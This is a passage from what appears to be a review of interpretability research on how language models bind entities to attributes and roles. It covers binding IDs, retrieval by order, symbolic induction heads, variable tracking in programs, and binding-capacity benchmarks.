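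- In lexical retrieval, it says "Ann", and the model finds that Ann loves "ale" in the first prompt.
- In reflexive retrieval, it contains a pointer to *pie* itself, so the model answers "pie".

If the copied vector has no effect, the answer remains "tea".

Reflexive retrieval is useful in a GPT-style model because a token's vector can't contain information about later tokens. If the question is "Who loves tea?", the target *Tim* comes before *tea* in the context, so the vector at *Tim* doesn't encode tea. A head searching for *tea* therefore wouldn't find *Tim* directly. The model must first compute a pointer to *Tim* and then follow it.

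In the example, a pointer to *pie* would produce the same answer as a copy of the word "pie". Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore changed the second prompt so that Ann loved cod, which the first prompt doesn't mention. Copying the vector at the same layer as before did not make the model say "cod", but copying it one layer later did. So the earlier vector contained a pointer, which had nothing to point to in the first prompt, and the later vector contained the answer itself.

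They tested nine Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on lists of 20 groups. Order largely determined the answer when it indicated one of the first or last groups. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of answers in the smallest Gemma model, and many of the other answers came from groups near the right one. The models otherwise relied mainly on the pointer when the target came first in its group, on the name when it came last, and on both when it was in between.

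Gur-Arieh and colleagues then described the combination with a formula. It scores each group by adding together a broad bump centred on the position and two sharp spikes, one for the name and one for the pointer. They fitted the formula to the smallest Gemma model's answers and measured how closely its predicted probabilities matched the real ones, where 1 means identical. The full formula reached 0.95. Position alone reached 0.44, worse than the 0.50 from giving every group the same probability. Replacing the broad bump with a spike lowered the full formula's result to about 0.85, so retrieval by order is indeed blurred.

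The formula still worked when they put irrelevant sentences between the groups. But with 10,000 tokens of them, the name had less influence, and the position signal almost disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first group. They suggest this could explain why language models tend to overlook information in the middle of long texts.

### Entities with several attributes

A group number is enough when each person has one attribute, but not when a text says where Sean was born and where he lives, and then the same for Jose. Feng and Steinhardt had studied combinations of a name, a country and a hobby, but held one of the three constant at a time.

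Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, studied how 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 and Qwen3 represent texts with several entities (people or objects) and several relations. They numbered the entities and the relations in the order the text introduced them. They then fitted a linear map from the vector at each attribute, such as the name of a city, to the numbers of its entity and relation. Two to five dimensions of a middle layer were enough for a nearly perfect fit. When plotted, the attributes formed a grid, with entities along one direction and relations along the other. Jose's current home would be in the cell for the second entity and the second relation.

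To test whether the models used this grid, the researchers asked questions by analogy, such as "given like Sean to Perm, Jose to?" The text says that Sean lives in Perm and Jose in Berlin, so the model has to infer the relation from Sean and Perm and apply it to Jose. When the researchers moved the vector at *Berlin* around the grid, "Berlin" scored highest with the vector in its proper cell, and lower the further away it was. Shifting the relation number at *Perm* in the question made the model favour the answer for the next relation. Disturbing the grid's directions reduced accuracy, while disturbing random directions had little or no effect.

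These cells are closer to roles than binding IDs are. "Where the second person lives" is a role with two parts, and the researchers could change each part separately. But the relation numbers follow the order in which relations appear in the text, so a cell might reflect word order more than meaning. Dai and colleagues tested this by changing the order of later entities' attributes. A map fitted to the rearranged texts still explained about 80% of the variation in the original numbers, and vice versa. The first entity's attributes stayed in their usual order, though, so word order may have contributed.

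They also found that attributes with similar relations lay close together. In one set of texts, for example, jobs a person had were near each other, and jobs the person hated were elsewhere. Position alone would not explain this grouping, because the group sizes varied between texts. But the relations also differed in whether they were positive or negative, so the grid may reflect attitude rather than the relation itself.

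A map fitted to one subject, such as cities, often worked poorly on another until the researchers shifted the vectors by an amount that depended on the two subjects. Because a head that reads the cells has to allow for these shifts, the roles are not quite independent of the subject.

### Changing a binding

Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, found that when a text moves objects between boxes, language models do not seem to update a record of the contents after every move, as a computer program normally would. They gave models texts about seven boxes with instructions to put in, remove or move objects, and trained linear probes on activations at the last token before the answer. In CodeLlama, a 13-billion-parameter model for programming, probes for which box held each mentioned object were right less than 30% of the time (chance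 was about 12%). Probes for whether an object was in the box that the question asked about were right nearly 90% of the time (chance was about 50%).

So the model seems to gather the relevant facts only after the question appears. It could still hold a full record that a linear probe can't read, but the researchers also found no sign of step-by-step updating across layers. When an object was added to a box, the model used the same order subspace as for the original description. It handled removal more crudely, marking the object with a tag that suppressed it everywhere, not just in the box it had left. Tang and colleagues used this to predict new kinds of mistake, which the models then made. Cancelling the tag partly fixed the problem.

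Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking in large language models*, studied how models track objects that are swapped between boxes. For example, Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. The text then swaps the contents of R and S and asks what is in R. Their results suggest that the model leaves the objects' tags unchanged rather than giving the sock Box R's tag. When it has to answer, it replaces Box R's tag with Box S's and uses that to find the sock.

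In Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, 38 of the 672 attention heads were enough for most of this behaviour. With only those heads active, the model was right 89% of the time, compared with 100% for the full model and 34% for random sets of 38 heads. One group of these heads appeared to determine which position the model attended to. Oh and Demberg took this group's attention weights from a prompt with different objects, where the correct answer came first, and copied them into the original prompt. The score of the rabbit, which was first in the original prompt, rose by 6.79, while the score of the egg, the other prompt's answer, rose by only 0.26. The weights therefore carried the answer's position and hardly any information about the object itself.

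They then tested whether these heads match binding IDs in their queries and keys. They shifted the query towards the wrong ID, or swapped the IDs in the keys, using average differences like those of Feng and Steinhardt. If the heads work by matching, either change alone should redirect attention to the wrong box and object, and the two together should cancel out. The table shows the average change in the log ratio of attention to the wrong ID to attention to the right one.

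| Model | Query shifted | Keys shifted | Both shifted | Random shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 9B | 2.66 | 2.08 | −0.12 | −0.28 |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 0.26 | 0.29 | −0.04 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | −0.46 | 1.32 | 1.69 | −0.10 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.18 | 1.20 | 0.98 | 0.17 |

The smaller Gemma model behaved as the matching account predicts. Shifting its query made the ratio about 14 times larger, and shifting the keys as well cancelled the effect. In the Llama models, only shifting the keys had a large effect, and shifting the query as well did not cancel it. Oh and Demberg conclude that Gemma matches queries with keys, while Llama relies mainly on the keys.

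The conclusion about Gemma rests mostly on the smaller model. In the larger one, shifting the query increased the ratio by only about 30% and changed which ID got the most attention in 4% of cases, compared with 8% for a random shift. The Llama results are also hard to interpret, since Llama's queries must contain something for the keys to match. The queries may encode the ID in a way that average differences do not capture, a limitation of the method that Oh and Demberg mention.

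### What queries and keys have in common

Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, looked more directly for the matching parts of queries and keys. Multiplying every element of a query by every element of a key gives a grid like those in tensor products. For each head, they averaged these grids over cases where the query and key matched on one feature, such as order, and subtracted the average over cases where the two did not match. The difference shows which directions in the query and key interact because of that feature.

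They applied this to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, using prompts with nine objects in nine boxes. Nine heads found the correct box often enough to study. In these heads, order usually took up two or three dimensions, and the object's name nine or ten. Swapping the order part of two boxes' keys moved some of the attention from the correct box to the other one, and so did swapping the name part. Swapping both moved most of it, whereas swapping random parts of the same size had negligible effects.

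This is good evidence that keys can encode a place in a structure separately from content. The researchers found the order directions using one fixed object in the question, and the directions still worked when the question was about other objects. But the same heads also used content, and some of the attention scores came from neither order nor content.

The small size of the order part may also explain the blur that Gur-Arieh and colleagues observed. Nine vectors can't all be orthogonal in three dimensions, so the tags for some positions must overlap. If neighbouring positions have similar tags, crosstalk would lead the model to answer from groups near the right one.

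### Binding in pictures

In a vision-language model, a vision encoder turns an image into a grid of vectors, one for each small region, and passes them to a language model, which answers questions about the image. In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) showed five such models pictures of three objects in a line, such as coloured squares. They then asked questions about the objects, for example what colour the square to the left of the green one was. Copying the vector at the last token from one run to another again gave a third answer in some middle layers. As with the drinks, the copied vector meant something like "the third square", and only later layers held the colour.

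Most of this information about order came from the vision encoder, and it wasn't confined to the objects. Exchanging the vectors at the left and right squares did not reliably change the answer, but exchanging whole strips of the image, including the background around the squares, did. The language model also had its own mechanism, which mattered mainly when the encoder's layout information was missing. When the researchers removed that information from the image vectors, accuracy fell but stayed above chance, and the language model formed its own order tags at the squares. Exchanging just the squares in its middle layers was then enough to change the answer.

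The findings also carried over to photographs. When Cui and colleagues strengthened the layout directions in every image vector, accuracy on questions about the positions of objects rose from 53% to 72% for a Gemma 3 model and from 60% to 82% for a small Qwen2 model. Strengthening random directions raised accuracy to only 57% and 65%. The researchers chose the strength separately for each question, which inflates the results, but the gains persisted when they chose the strength on some images and tested it on others.

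### Role or list order

For the first type of composability, a key must be independent of the filler it helps retrieve, but it can depend on other content. When a model finds what Ann loves by searching for "Ann", it uses the role "thing that Ann loves". This is a specific role, like Smolensky's "attacker of the alligator", and any food can fill it. Retrieval by order also meets this requirement. Reflexive retrieval does not, because its pointer identifies the filler itself, so an earlier step must already have found the right one.

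The experiments therefore support Kurth-Nelson and colleagues' claim that attention can retrieve whatever currently fills a role. But the content-independent part of the tags seems to encode mostly list order, at least in prompts where order is enough to find the answer.

How much a model relies on order also depends on its design. In *Shifting Mechanisms*, Enouen and Galhotra (2026) repeated Gur-Arieh and colleagues' test on 22 models. Some used RoPE in the same way in every layer, while others varied its settings between layers or left it out of some. Among answers that fitted one of the three kinds of retrieval, order accounted for about 37% to 65% in the uniform models and 22% to about 35% in the mixed ones. Several other differences between the models could have contributed to this gap.

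A more controlled comparison used small models that differed only in their use of RoPE and full attention. The baseline, with both in every layer, retrieved by order in 17.6% of cases and by name in 56.6%. Removing RoPE from the layers that see the whole text changed these figures to 10.0% and 68.6%. Restricting half the layers to nearby tokens, while keeping RoPE everywhere, did not cause this shift. Attention itself therefore doesn't force a model to retrieve by order.

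"Second item" is a role, but a different one from "agent" or "patient". In "The python attacked the alligator. The lion was attacked by the goat", a binding ID could tie the python to the alligator and the goat to the lion, but it would not show who attacked whom. Word order would not show this either, because the second sentence is passive. The cells that Dai and colleagues found could represent such roles, but their texts did not test these reversals. Most of the other prompts repeat one sentence pattern with different names, so each position always has the same role. The vectors may also hold information that these tests miss. For example, *Slot Machines* (2026) reports that the vectors at one entity also describe the previous entity, in a separate slot.

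Patching can show that a piece of internal activity is enough to change an answer in a predicted way, but not that the model has no other method, as the backup mechanism in the vision-language models illustrates. Prakash and colleagues also patched only stories that the model had answered correctly, so their results explain its successes better than its failures. Outside researchers can patch only models whose weights are available, which excludes the strongest models of late 2026.

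The largest gap concerns compounds, since none of these experiments tests whether a model can tag a whole event and still keep track of the roles inside it. Dai and colleagues leave open how a model assigns its numbers when an attribute becomes an entity later in the text. Nested events require this. If a ranger saw an attack, the attack is what the ranger saw, but it also has its own agent and patient.

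## How trained networks represent variables and abstract rules

Binding IDs tie a particular person to a particular country, and much of what they encode is list order. A role such as "agent" is more general, because it applies to any event and any animal. To look for such roles, researchers have studied tasks whose fillers are meaningless tokens or single letters, so that a network can't get the answer from learned associations with the fillers.

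### Roles in patterns of arbitrary tokens

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave language models patterns of the form ABA or ABB, where A and B are the roles and random tokens are the fillers. One prompt had two examples, "iac ilege iac" and "ptest yi ptest", followed by "ks ixe". The right continuation is *ks*, because the third item in each example repeats the first. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 got 95% of such prompts right.

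Yang and colleagues propose that three kinds of attention head produce the answer:

1. Symbol abstraction heads, in early layers, turn tokens into roles. At the second *iac*, such a head looks for a matching token and finds the first *iac*. The value it copies encodes where that token stood in the example, not which token it was. "Same as the first item" amounts to A. In "iac ilege ilege", the match would be with the second item, which amounts to B.
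2. Symbolic induction heads, in middle layers, predict the next role. At the end of the prompt, they attend to the third item of each complete example, where they find A, and copy it.
3. Retrieval heads, in later layers, turn the role back into a token. Their query now contains A, which matches the key at *ks*, so they copy *ks*.

The retrieval heads therefore perform unbinding, and the symbol abstraction heads do the reverse.

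To tell a head that carries a role from one that carries a token, Yang and colleagues used pairs of prompts like this one:

| | First prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | iac ilege iac | ilege iac iac |
| Example 2 | ptest yi ptest | yi ptest ptest |
| To complete | ks ixe | ixe ks |
| Rule | ABA | ABB |
| Answer | ks | ks |

The two prompts have the same third items and answers, but in different roles. Copying a head's output from the second prompt into the first should change nothing if the output encodes only the token. If it encodes the role, the model should shift towards *ixe*, the answer the ABB rule gives in the first prompt. The researchers found symbol abstraction heads by copying outputs at the third items, and symbolic induction heads by copying them at the final position. For retrieval heads, they kept the ABA rule in both prompts and swapped *ks* and *ixe*, so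 that the answer changed but its role did not.

They measured each effect as the change in the gap between the two answers' logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities. In the large Llama model, the strongest single heads changed this gap by about 0.5 for symbol abstraction, 1 for symbolic induction and 1.2 for retrieval. A change of 1 multiplies the odds between the two answers by about 2.7, so each head has a modest effect on its own. But when the researchers removed heads of any one kind, starting with the strongest, the probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero. Removing the weakest heads from the same layers had that effect only after nearly all of the model's 5,120 heads were gone.

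However, the heads' outputs were not purely abstract. Yang and colleagues measured how similar the outputs were across many prompts. The table shows how well that similarity correlated with matching roles and with matching tokens.

| Output of | Same role | Same token |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction heads | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| Symbolic induction heads | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| Retrieval heads | 0.11 | 0.35 |

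Symbol abstraction heads let through some information about the token. But for both symbol abstraction and symbolic induction heads, a linear probe trained to tell A from B on one set of tokens was more than 98% accurate on a completely different set, so part of their output encodes the role in the same way whatever token fills it. The role pattern was also weaker when the model answered wrongly. For symbolic induction heads, the correlation was 0.63 on correct answers and 0.49 on errors.

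Yang and colleagues tested 13 models from four families. The Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models performed the task almost perfectly when given ten examples, and had all three kinds of head. The four GPT-2 models did poorly and had few or no symbol abstraction heads. This fits the idea that the task depends on these heads, although GPT-2 differs from the newer models in many other ways.

### How general these heads are

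The same three stages appeared when the large Llama model worked on analogies between letter strings ("i j k" becomes "i j l") and between words ("rich" is to "poor" as "energetic" is to "idle"), but the model did not always use the same heads. The scores that identified symbolic induction heads had a correlation of 0.54 between the ABA and ABB rules, but −0.63 between synonyms and antonyms, so heads that helped with one of these word relations tended not to help with the other. The model seems to have repeated a strategy in several places rather than used a single system for handling variables. In the letter task, feed-forward layers rather than attention apparently changed *k* to *l*, after retrieval heads had fetched the *k*.

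Symbolic induction heads are also nearly the same heads that produce function vectors, with a correlation of 0.86 between the two scores. A function vector is internal activity that makes a model perform a task, such as giving antonyms, when a researcher adds it to an unrelated prompt. *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (2026) cites evidence that function vectors can change a model's behaviour while still depending on the format of the input. The output of symbolic induction heads may therefore depend on how the prompt is laid out, even if it doesn't depend on which tokens fill the pattern.

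The heads appear to be ready before a model has seen any examples. Wessel, in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, traced the three stages in three families of models and found them already working while accuracy was still low. Copying activity from prompts with a different number of examples raised accuracy from 1% to 56% on prompts with no examples and from 17% to 88% on prompts with one. Function vectors could largely replace the induction stage, but only if the retrieval stage was intact. These results suggest that the examples specify which rule to apply, and that the ability to apply such rules is already in the model's weights.

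These results are strong evidence for the first type of composability, since any token can take the role A. They provide much less evidence for the second, because the model handles only two arrangements of two roles and never has to treat "ks ixe ks" as one item in a larger pattern. A harder test would use lines whose items are themselves patterns, such as an ABA pattern in which each A is an ABB sequence.

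### Following variables through a program

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, studied a task in which the result of one lookup feeds the next. Each program had 16 assignments and a final line asking for the value of one variable. If the program contains "b = 8", "q = b" and "z = q", for example, the value of *z* is 8, and finding it takes three steps. The chains were one to four steps long, and the other lines formed chains that led elsewhere. The researchers trained a 12-layer transformer with 37.8 million parameters on 450,000 such programs, and it learned in three stages:

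| Training steps | Accuracy | Apparent method |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 800 | About 12% | Answer with some digit |
| 1,200 to 14,000 | 56% | Prefer numbers on the first two lines |
| 34,000 to 105,400 | From 56% to over 99.9% | Follow the chain |

In the middle stage, the network did better on long chains than on short ones. A long chain usually starts near the top of the program, so the number on line 1 was often the right answer. Accuracy on one-step programs improved more slowly, even though one line gives the answer directly, because that line could be anywhere. By the end, chain length made no clear difference. The four lengths were equally common, so overall accuracy above 99.9% means accuracy of at least about 99.6% on each length.

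Wu and colleagues traced the final method by changing the number at the start of a chain and copying the resulting activity into the original run, one place at a time. In the example, the number 8 first reaches the *b* in "q = b", then the *q* in "z = q", and then the *z* in the question. Most of these steps happen in layers 6 to 9, and heads in layer 11 move the number to the position where the network answers.

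At the end of each program line, the residual stream held the variable's name and its number in separate subspaces. Swapping only the number part between programs changed the answer as predicted in 92% of cases, and swapping only the name part did so in 87%. So the network stores a binding by keeping both parts at one position, where a later head can search by name and copy the number. A network trained without 10% of the possible letter-digit pairings learned just as well and handled the missing pairings, which directly tests whether a familiar role can take a new filler.

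One head in layer 8 took part in both the second and third steps of the chain. One layer can't do two dependent lookups in a row, but this overlap suggests that the network keeps names and numbers in a similar form across steps, so it doesn't need an entirely new mechanism for each. This bears on the concern that a head that retrieves fillers at one level of nesting may be useless at the next.

The network also did well on chains of up to 13 steps, provided the answer was not on the first two lines. It had only 12 layers, so it can't have followed 13 links at one per layer. It may have learned a shortcut like the one Sanford and colleagues described. But the test is easier than it looks if these programs had the usual 16 assignments, because a 13-step chain left only three other lines, and the network had at most four numbers to choose from.

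The trained network still used the early shortcut when the answer was on line 1, moving that number straight to the final position in its first layers. Its accuracy on these programs fell sharply when they had fewer than 14 lines or more than 17, but it stayed accurate on programs with the answer further down at lengths from 2 to 25 lines. The 99.9% accuracy figure therefore combines results from two methods, only one of which works outside the training conditions.

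Wu and colleagues also trained linear probes to read the value of every variable from the vector at the end of each line. The best probe got 31% of the assigned values right, and got the complete set right only 9% of the time. Wu and colleagues suggest that the network tracks only the bindings it needs, but this can't be quite right, because the question comes last and a GPT-style network can't use it when processing earlier lines. If the number 8 reaches "z = q" before the network processes the question about *z*, numbers should also travel along the chains that the question doesn't involve. A better explanation is that the network keeps each value at the line that defines the variable and has no central table of variables.

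The network in this study goes slightly beyond the first type of composability, because the value it retrieves for one variable becomes the filler of another. But that value is always a single digit. The value of *z*, for example, is just 8 and doesn't include *b* or *q*, so the network never has to preserve the parts of a compound while moving it.

### Rearranging fillers without a code for the function

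In *Circuit explained* (Tang, Lake and Jazayeri, 2026), the network has to learn a new function from an example in the prompt and apply it to new arguments. In one prompt, A is red, B is blue and D is pink, and applying the function S in "B S D" gives "pink blue pink". The network must then work out "A S B". S outputs its second argument, then its first, then its second again, so the answer is "blue red blue". Functions and colours change from prompt to prompt. The transformer had a two-layer encoder, which processes the whole prompt, and a two-layer decoder, which generates the answer. It was trained on 10,000 prompts, and 94% of its answers were correct on 2,000 others with new combinations of functions and colours.

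Tang, Lake and Jazayeri worked backwards from the output to find which heads mattered, and arrived at a procedure with three steps:

1. Unbind. Each colour in "pink blue pink" finds its letter in "B S D" and takes on that letter's place. Pink belongs to D, which is third, and blue belongs to B, which is first. The example now reads "third, first, third".
2. Rebind. The letters A and B look up their places in the question, where A is first and B is third. Red and blue take on these places from their letters.
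3. Produce. The decoder goes through "third, first, third" and for each entry looks for the colour with the same place. It finds blue, red and blue.

The last step is almost textbook role-based unbinding, in which the place is the role and the colour is the filler. The query contains the place that the function specifies, the keys contain each colour's place in the question, and the values contain the colours.

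To test the account, the researchers swapped the positions of the two letters at the start of the rebinding step and left the other side of the match unchanged. The main output head then attended to blue where it had attended to red, and vice versa. Randomly shuffling positions did not have this effect. The swap reduced accuracy only from 94% to 76%, because other heads do part of the same job. A larger network that learned functions with up to five arguments developed a similar set of heads.

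Linear probes could not identify which function the prompt had defined at any position. Tang, Lake and Jazayeri conclude that the network does not encode what a function means and simply moves fillers to new places. This differs from how large models apply a rule with function vectors. But the network does have the information that defines the function, spread over the tokens of the example as "third" at one colour and "first" at the next, so a probe for a single label would miss it.

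This circuit comes closer than the others to reusing a structure, since it takes an arrangement from one set of fillers and applies it to another. But the arrangements had probably appeared in training. A function of two arguments with two to five outputs can have at most 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 60 different patterns, and 10,000 training prompts with two to four functions each must have covered most of them many times. No question used the output of one function as the input to another. The researchers say that several functions or recursive ones would need more complex circuits.

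The network had also learned roles based on token position, such as "third token", rather than argument roles, such as "second argument". The two sets of roles match only while the function symbol stays in the middle, so accuracy fell to chance when the researchers wrote "S A B" instead of "A S B".

### A whole sentence in one vector

None of these circuits needs to hold a complete structure in one place. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) looked for such structures with a method related to ROLE. Soulos and colleagues had used ROLE to replace a recurrent network's vectors with sums of tensor products. The main difference is that in the new method the researchers specify the roles, such as "subject" and "object".

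They first applied it to small networks that copied, reversed or interleaved lists of letters. One was a transformer whose decoder could see only a single vector, so that vector had to hold the whole list. When the roles gave each letter's position counted from both ends of the list, the substitute vectors produced the right output at least 97% of the time on average for every task and type of network. They did badly when every letter had the same role.

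The researchers studied seven large language models, using the vector at the full stop, the first position with access to the whole sentence. Tensor products again approximated the vectors closely. In the vector for "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", the researchers could move *clever* from the subject to the object, and the model then behaved as if it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". The approximation also worked for new pairings of a word with a role. When the researchers fitted it to sentences in which *scientist* was never the subject, it still predicted the vectors for sentences in which *scientist* was the subject. This would be surprising if the models had a separate, unrelated code for each pairing.

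This is the best evidence here that a trained transformer stores something like a compound, with several fillers and roles in one vector. Some of the sentences described two events, as in "The polite runner avoided the magician after the sailor hired the photographer". But a flat list of roles, such as "subject of the second clause", could also describe these sentences, so a good fit doesn't show that the model can treat the hiring as a single item and give it a new role elsewhere. McCoy and colleagues point out that their approximation may contain distinctions the network lacks.

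### Whether "symbolic" is the right word

Yang and colleagues call their mechanism symbolic because the code for a role is the same whatever fills it, and because the role works as a pointer to content stored elsewhere. They see the result as partly vindicating Fodor and Pylyshyn, since the networks seem to have acquired abstract reasoning by developing their own symbol processing. They leave open whether the models carry out symbolic processes exactly or only approximate them, because the heads' outputs contain traces of token identity. People's reasoning also depends on content, so an approximation might be the better model of human thought.

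Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, distinguish between calling a problem symbolic and calling the process that solves it symbolic. Completing ABA patterns and running a program are both symbolic problems, but a network could solve either by a process that only resembles symbol manipulation. Language models have also trained on text, code and mathematics, which are all products of symbolic systems. Griffiths and colleagues therefore think that symbols clearly help to describe the problem, but that good behaviour no longer counts as evidence for a symbolic process. Such evidence would have to come from understanding how networks produce the behaviour. They add that the circuits found so far often break when the wording changes slightly.

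The circuit studies give mixed evidence that trained networks represent variables. In all three, some internal code for a role or variable is largely independent of its filler, and changing that code changes the answer as predicted. By that standard, "variable" is a fair description. But a variable in an ordinary program works the same way wherever it occurs, and these codes often do not. The role in Tang, Lake and Jazayeri's network depends on the position of the function symbol, and the program-running network treats line 1 differently from the other lines.

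None of the three circuits combines its symbols into larger expressions either, though Fodor and Pylyshyn's classical view requires this. "Variable binding" therefore describes what the circuits do more accurately than "symbol processing", which suggests that they meet all the requirements of the classical view.

Different mechanisms can also produce the same outward signs. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* reports that small transformers trained from scratch on a similar pattern task developed symbol abstraction heads but neither of the other two kinds. The networks stored the two query tokens in separate subspaces and, depending on the rule, rotated one of them into the position from which the network reads its answer. Roles still governed the output, but no head looked up a filler by its role. The signs of abstract roles appeared even in networks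 without attention, so, like binding IDs, they can't simply be credited to attention.

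## How many bindings models hold and when they mix them up

A mechanism that retrieves the right filler from two or three bindings may fail when there are thirty. *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) measures how many bindings it takes for this to happen in open models with up to 12 billion parameters. Each prompt lists *K* pairs of an entity and a one-word task, then asks for one entity's task. Some prompts also have unrelated text between the list and the question. The model is right if it scores the correct word above the other 24 task words, so random guessing is right 4% of the time.

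### Counting bindings

Their main measure, *K*₅₀, is the number of pairs at which recall has fallen halfway from its level with one pair to chance. If a model recalls a single pair 96% of the time, its *K*₅₀ is the number of pairs at which it is right 50% of the time. For 11 models with at most 3 billion parameters, they found that

*K*₅₀ = *cN*^0.82

Here *N* is the number of parameters and *c* is a constant. Ten times as many parameters would multiply *K*₅₀ by about 6.6. On a logarithmic scale, size accounts for about 73% of the variation between models (*R*² = 0.73). But the models come from only four families, and the exponent's uncertainty range is 0.67 to 1.25, so a tenfold increase in size could multiply *K*₅₀ by about 5 to 18.

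Broader measurements across 29 models recorded the smallest tested *K* at which recall fell below the halfway point. In the Pythia family, this threshold was 3 pairs at 410 million parameters, 4 at 1.4 billion, 6 at 2.8 billion, and 4 at both 6.9 billion and 12 billion, so a 29-fold increase in size made almost no difference. Across all 29 models, the median was 3 for those with training recipes (including data, architecture and training method) from before 2023 and 16 for those with newer recipes. In the newer Qwen2.5 family, the threshold rose from 3 pairs at 0.5 billion parameters to 24, the highest value the test could record, at 3 billion, but was 16 at 7 billion. The older and newer groups overlap, since one older model also reached 24 and one newer model reached only 6.

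A threshold of 3 is low, because a model could reach about 2 without retaining any bindings. If it remembered which task words were in the list but not whose they were, it could pick one at random and be right every time with one pair and half the time with two. The weaker models did retain some bindings, though. With eight pairs and no filler text, they were right 27% to 38% of the time, compared with 12.5% for picking a listed word at random.

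It isn't clear how much of the difference between models comes from size and how much from the recipe. Ravulapalli and Chadha detected no effect of recipe among the 11 small models after controlling for size. But only three of those models were newer, and the fit left out a fourth, the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2, because its recall had not fallen halfway even with 64 pairs. Leaving out a small, newer model with an unusually high capacity makes a recipe effect harder to find. The two sets of measurements also conflict for some models, such as the 1.3-billion-parameter OPT, which had a threshold of 10 pairs but a *K*₅₀ of 38.

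Adding 256 tokens of filler text cut median recall of eight pairs from 54% to 20%, not far above what a random choice among the listed words would give. Even with a single pair, the filler lowered recall by a median of 14 percentage points. *K*₅₀ roughly halved when measured against recall without filler, but hardly changed when measured against each model's recall of a single pair with filler. Filler may therefore make every binding harder to retrieve, rather than reduce the number a model can hold.

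Ravulapalli and Chadha also show that one can't distinguish these possibilities from recall alone. Lucky guesses aside, a model with 50% recall may have lost half of the bindings, or stored them all and failed to retrieve half. They tested whether errors arise because models confuse entities with similar vectors, as crosstalk between overlapping roles would suggest. In seven models, a pair's place in the list helped predict errors, and the overlap between entity vectors added almost nothing to the prediction. However, they took these vectors at the entity's name, which comes before its task, so the vectors can't contain the binding, and crosstalk between binding tags at later tokens remains possible.

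The results come from small open models and one artificial task. Longer lists also contain more tokens, so the study doesn't fully separate the effect of more bindings from the effect of longer text. The bindings never change within a prompt, whereas many real tasks involve replacing one binding with another.

### When new values replace old ones

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, tested such replacements on a wide range of open and commercial models. A prompt gives a stream of updates such as "visual art: Pollock; tools: plunger; visual art: seascape" and then asks for the latest value in each category. With 46 categories and 3 to 400 values for each, accuracy fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of values. The wrong answers were mostly earlier values from the same category. Accuracy also fell when prompt length was held constant, so length can't be the whole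 cause. Larger models declined more slowly, but a longer context window made no significant difference, and instructions to ignore the old values helped little.

*Pollock* and *seascape* both remain available under "visual art", just as the python and the crocodile both had the agent mark. The model also has to use order, and a noisy order signal won't reliably separate the last of 300 values from the one before it. Tang and colleagues also found no sign of a running record in which a new value could replace the old one.

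*LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (Chattaraj and Raj, 2026) tested 39 models on a similar task, asking for either the first value or the latest. With 300 values per category, average accuracy was 25% for first values and 3% for latest ones. Every model was better overall at recalling first values, but the gap varied widely. The paper combines accuracy across all tested lengths into a score with a maximum of about 188. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 178 for first values and 170 for latest ones, while OpenAI's o1 scored 186 and 22.

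They suggest that early tokens have an advantage because every later token can attend to them. This may contribute, but it can't explain why one transformer was nearly balanced and another was not. Their finding that size helps with first values but not with latest ones is also weak, because it relies on estimated sizes for commercial models, including the same 2.5 trillion parameters for GPT-5 and its "mini" and "nano" versions.

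Less than 1% of the errors in either condition were values from the wrong category. This is weak evidence that models almost never confuse one binding with another, because every value was a real example of its category. A model can rule out "harpsichord" as a kind of visual art without retaining any binding. These experiments therefore measure whether a model can distinguish an old filler from a new one, and hardly test whether it can match a filler to its role.

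Competing information matters less when the question clearly identifies its target. In *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026) gave five models with 4 to 14 billion parameters several chains of facts, such as "A becomes B" and "B transforms to C", and asked about one chain. Distracting chains with similar kinds of entities did not lower accuracy, because the names in the question identified the right chain. But when the models had to infer one element of the chain that the text had previously stated, accuracy fell from 91% to 54%. Names are evidently valuable cues. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues arranged the input so that neither the name nor the pointer matched anything in the text, the model they tested relied instead on noisy information about order.

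### Two entities at one position

With a list of pairs, a model can keep each binding near the words that express it. A compound is harder because one position may have to hold several bindings. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey examined what a single token encodes about different entities, mainly in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3. Their prompts described eight characters in four sentences each, and each description implied one of 15 traits, such as calm or brave. They took the model's middle-layer vectors at the full stops.

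Bogdan and Lindsey trained four linear classifiers together on these vectors, along with a router for each character that sets how much weight each classifier gets at a given position. An ordinary linear probe would learn only one way to read a trait from the vectors. Bogdan and Lindsey trained the combined probe to predict the trait of every character introduced so far, without specifying which classifier to use for which character.

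One classifier learned to read the trait of the character currently being described, and another the trait of the previous character. The researchers call these the current-entity and prior-entity slots. The two classifiers' weights had a correlation of only 0.11, so the model represents "this character is calm" and "the previous character is calm" in largely separate directions. Averaged over all characters and positions, accuracy was 30% with one classifier, 47% with two and 56% with four, compared with about 7% for guessing. The probe was nearly perfect for the current character, good for the previous one and much worse for characters further back, except for the first in the list.

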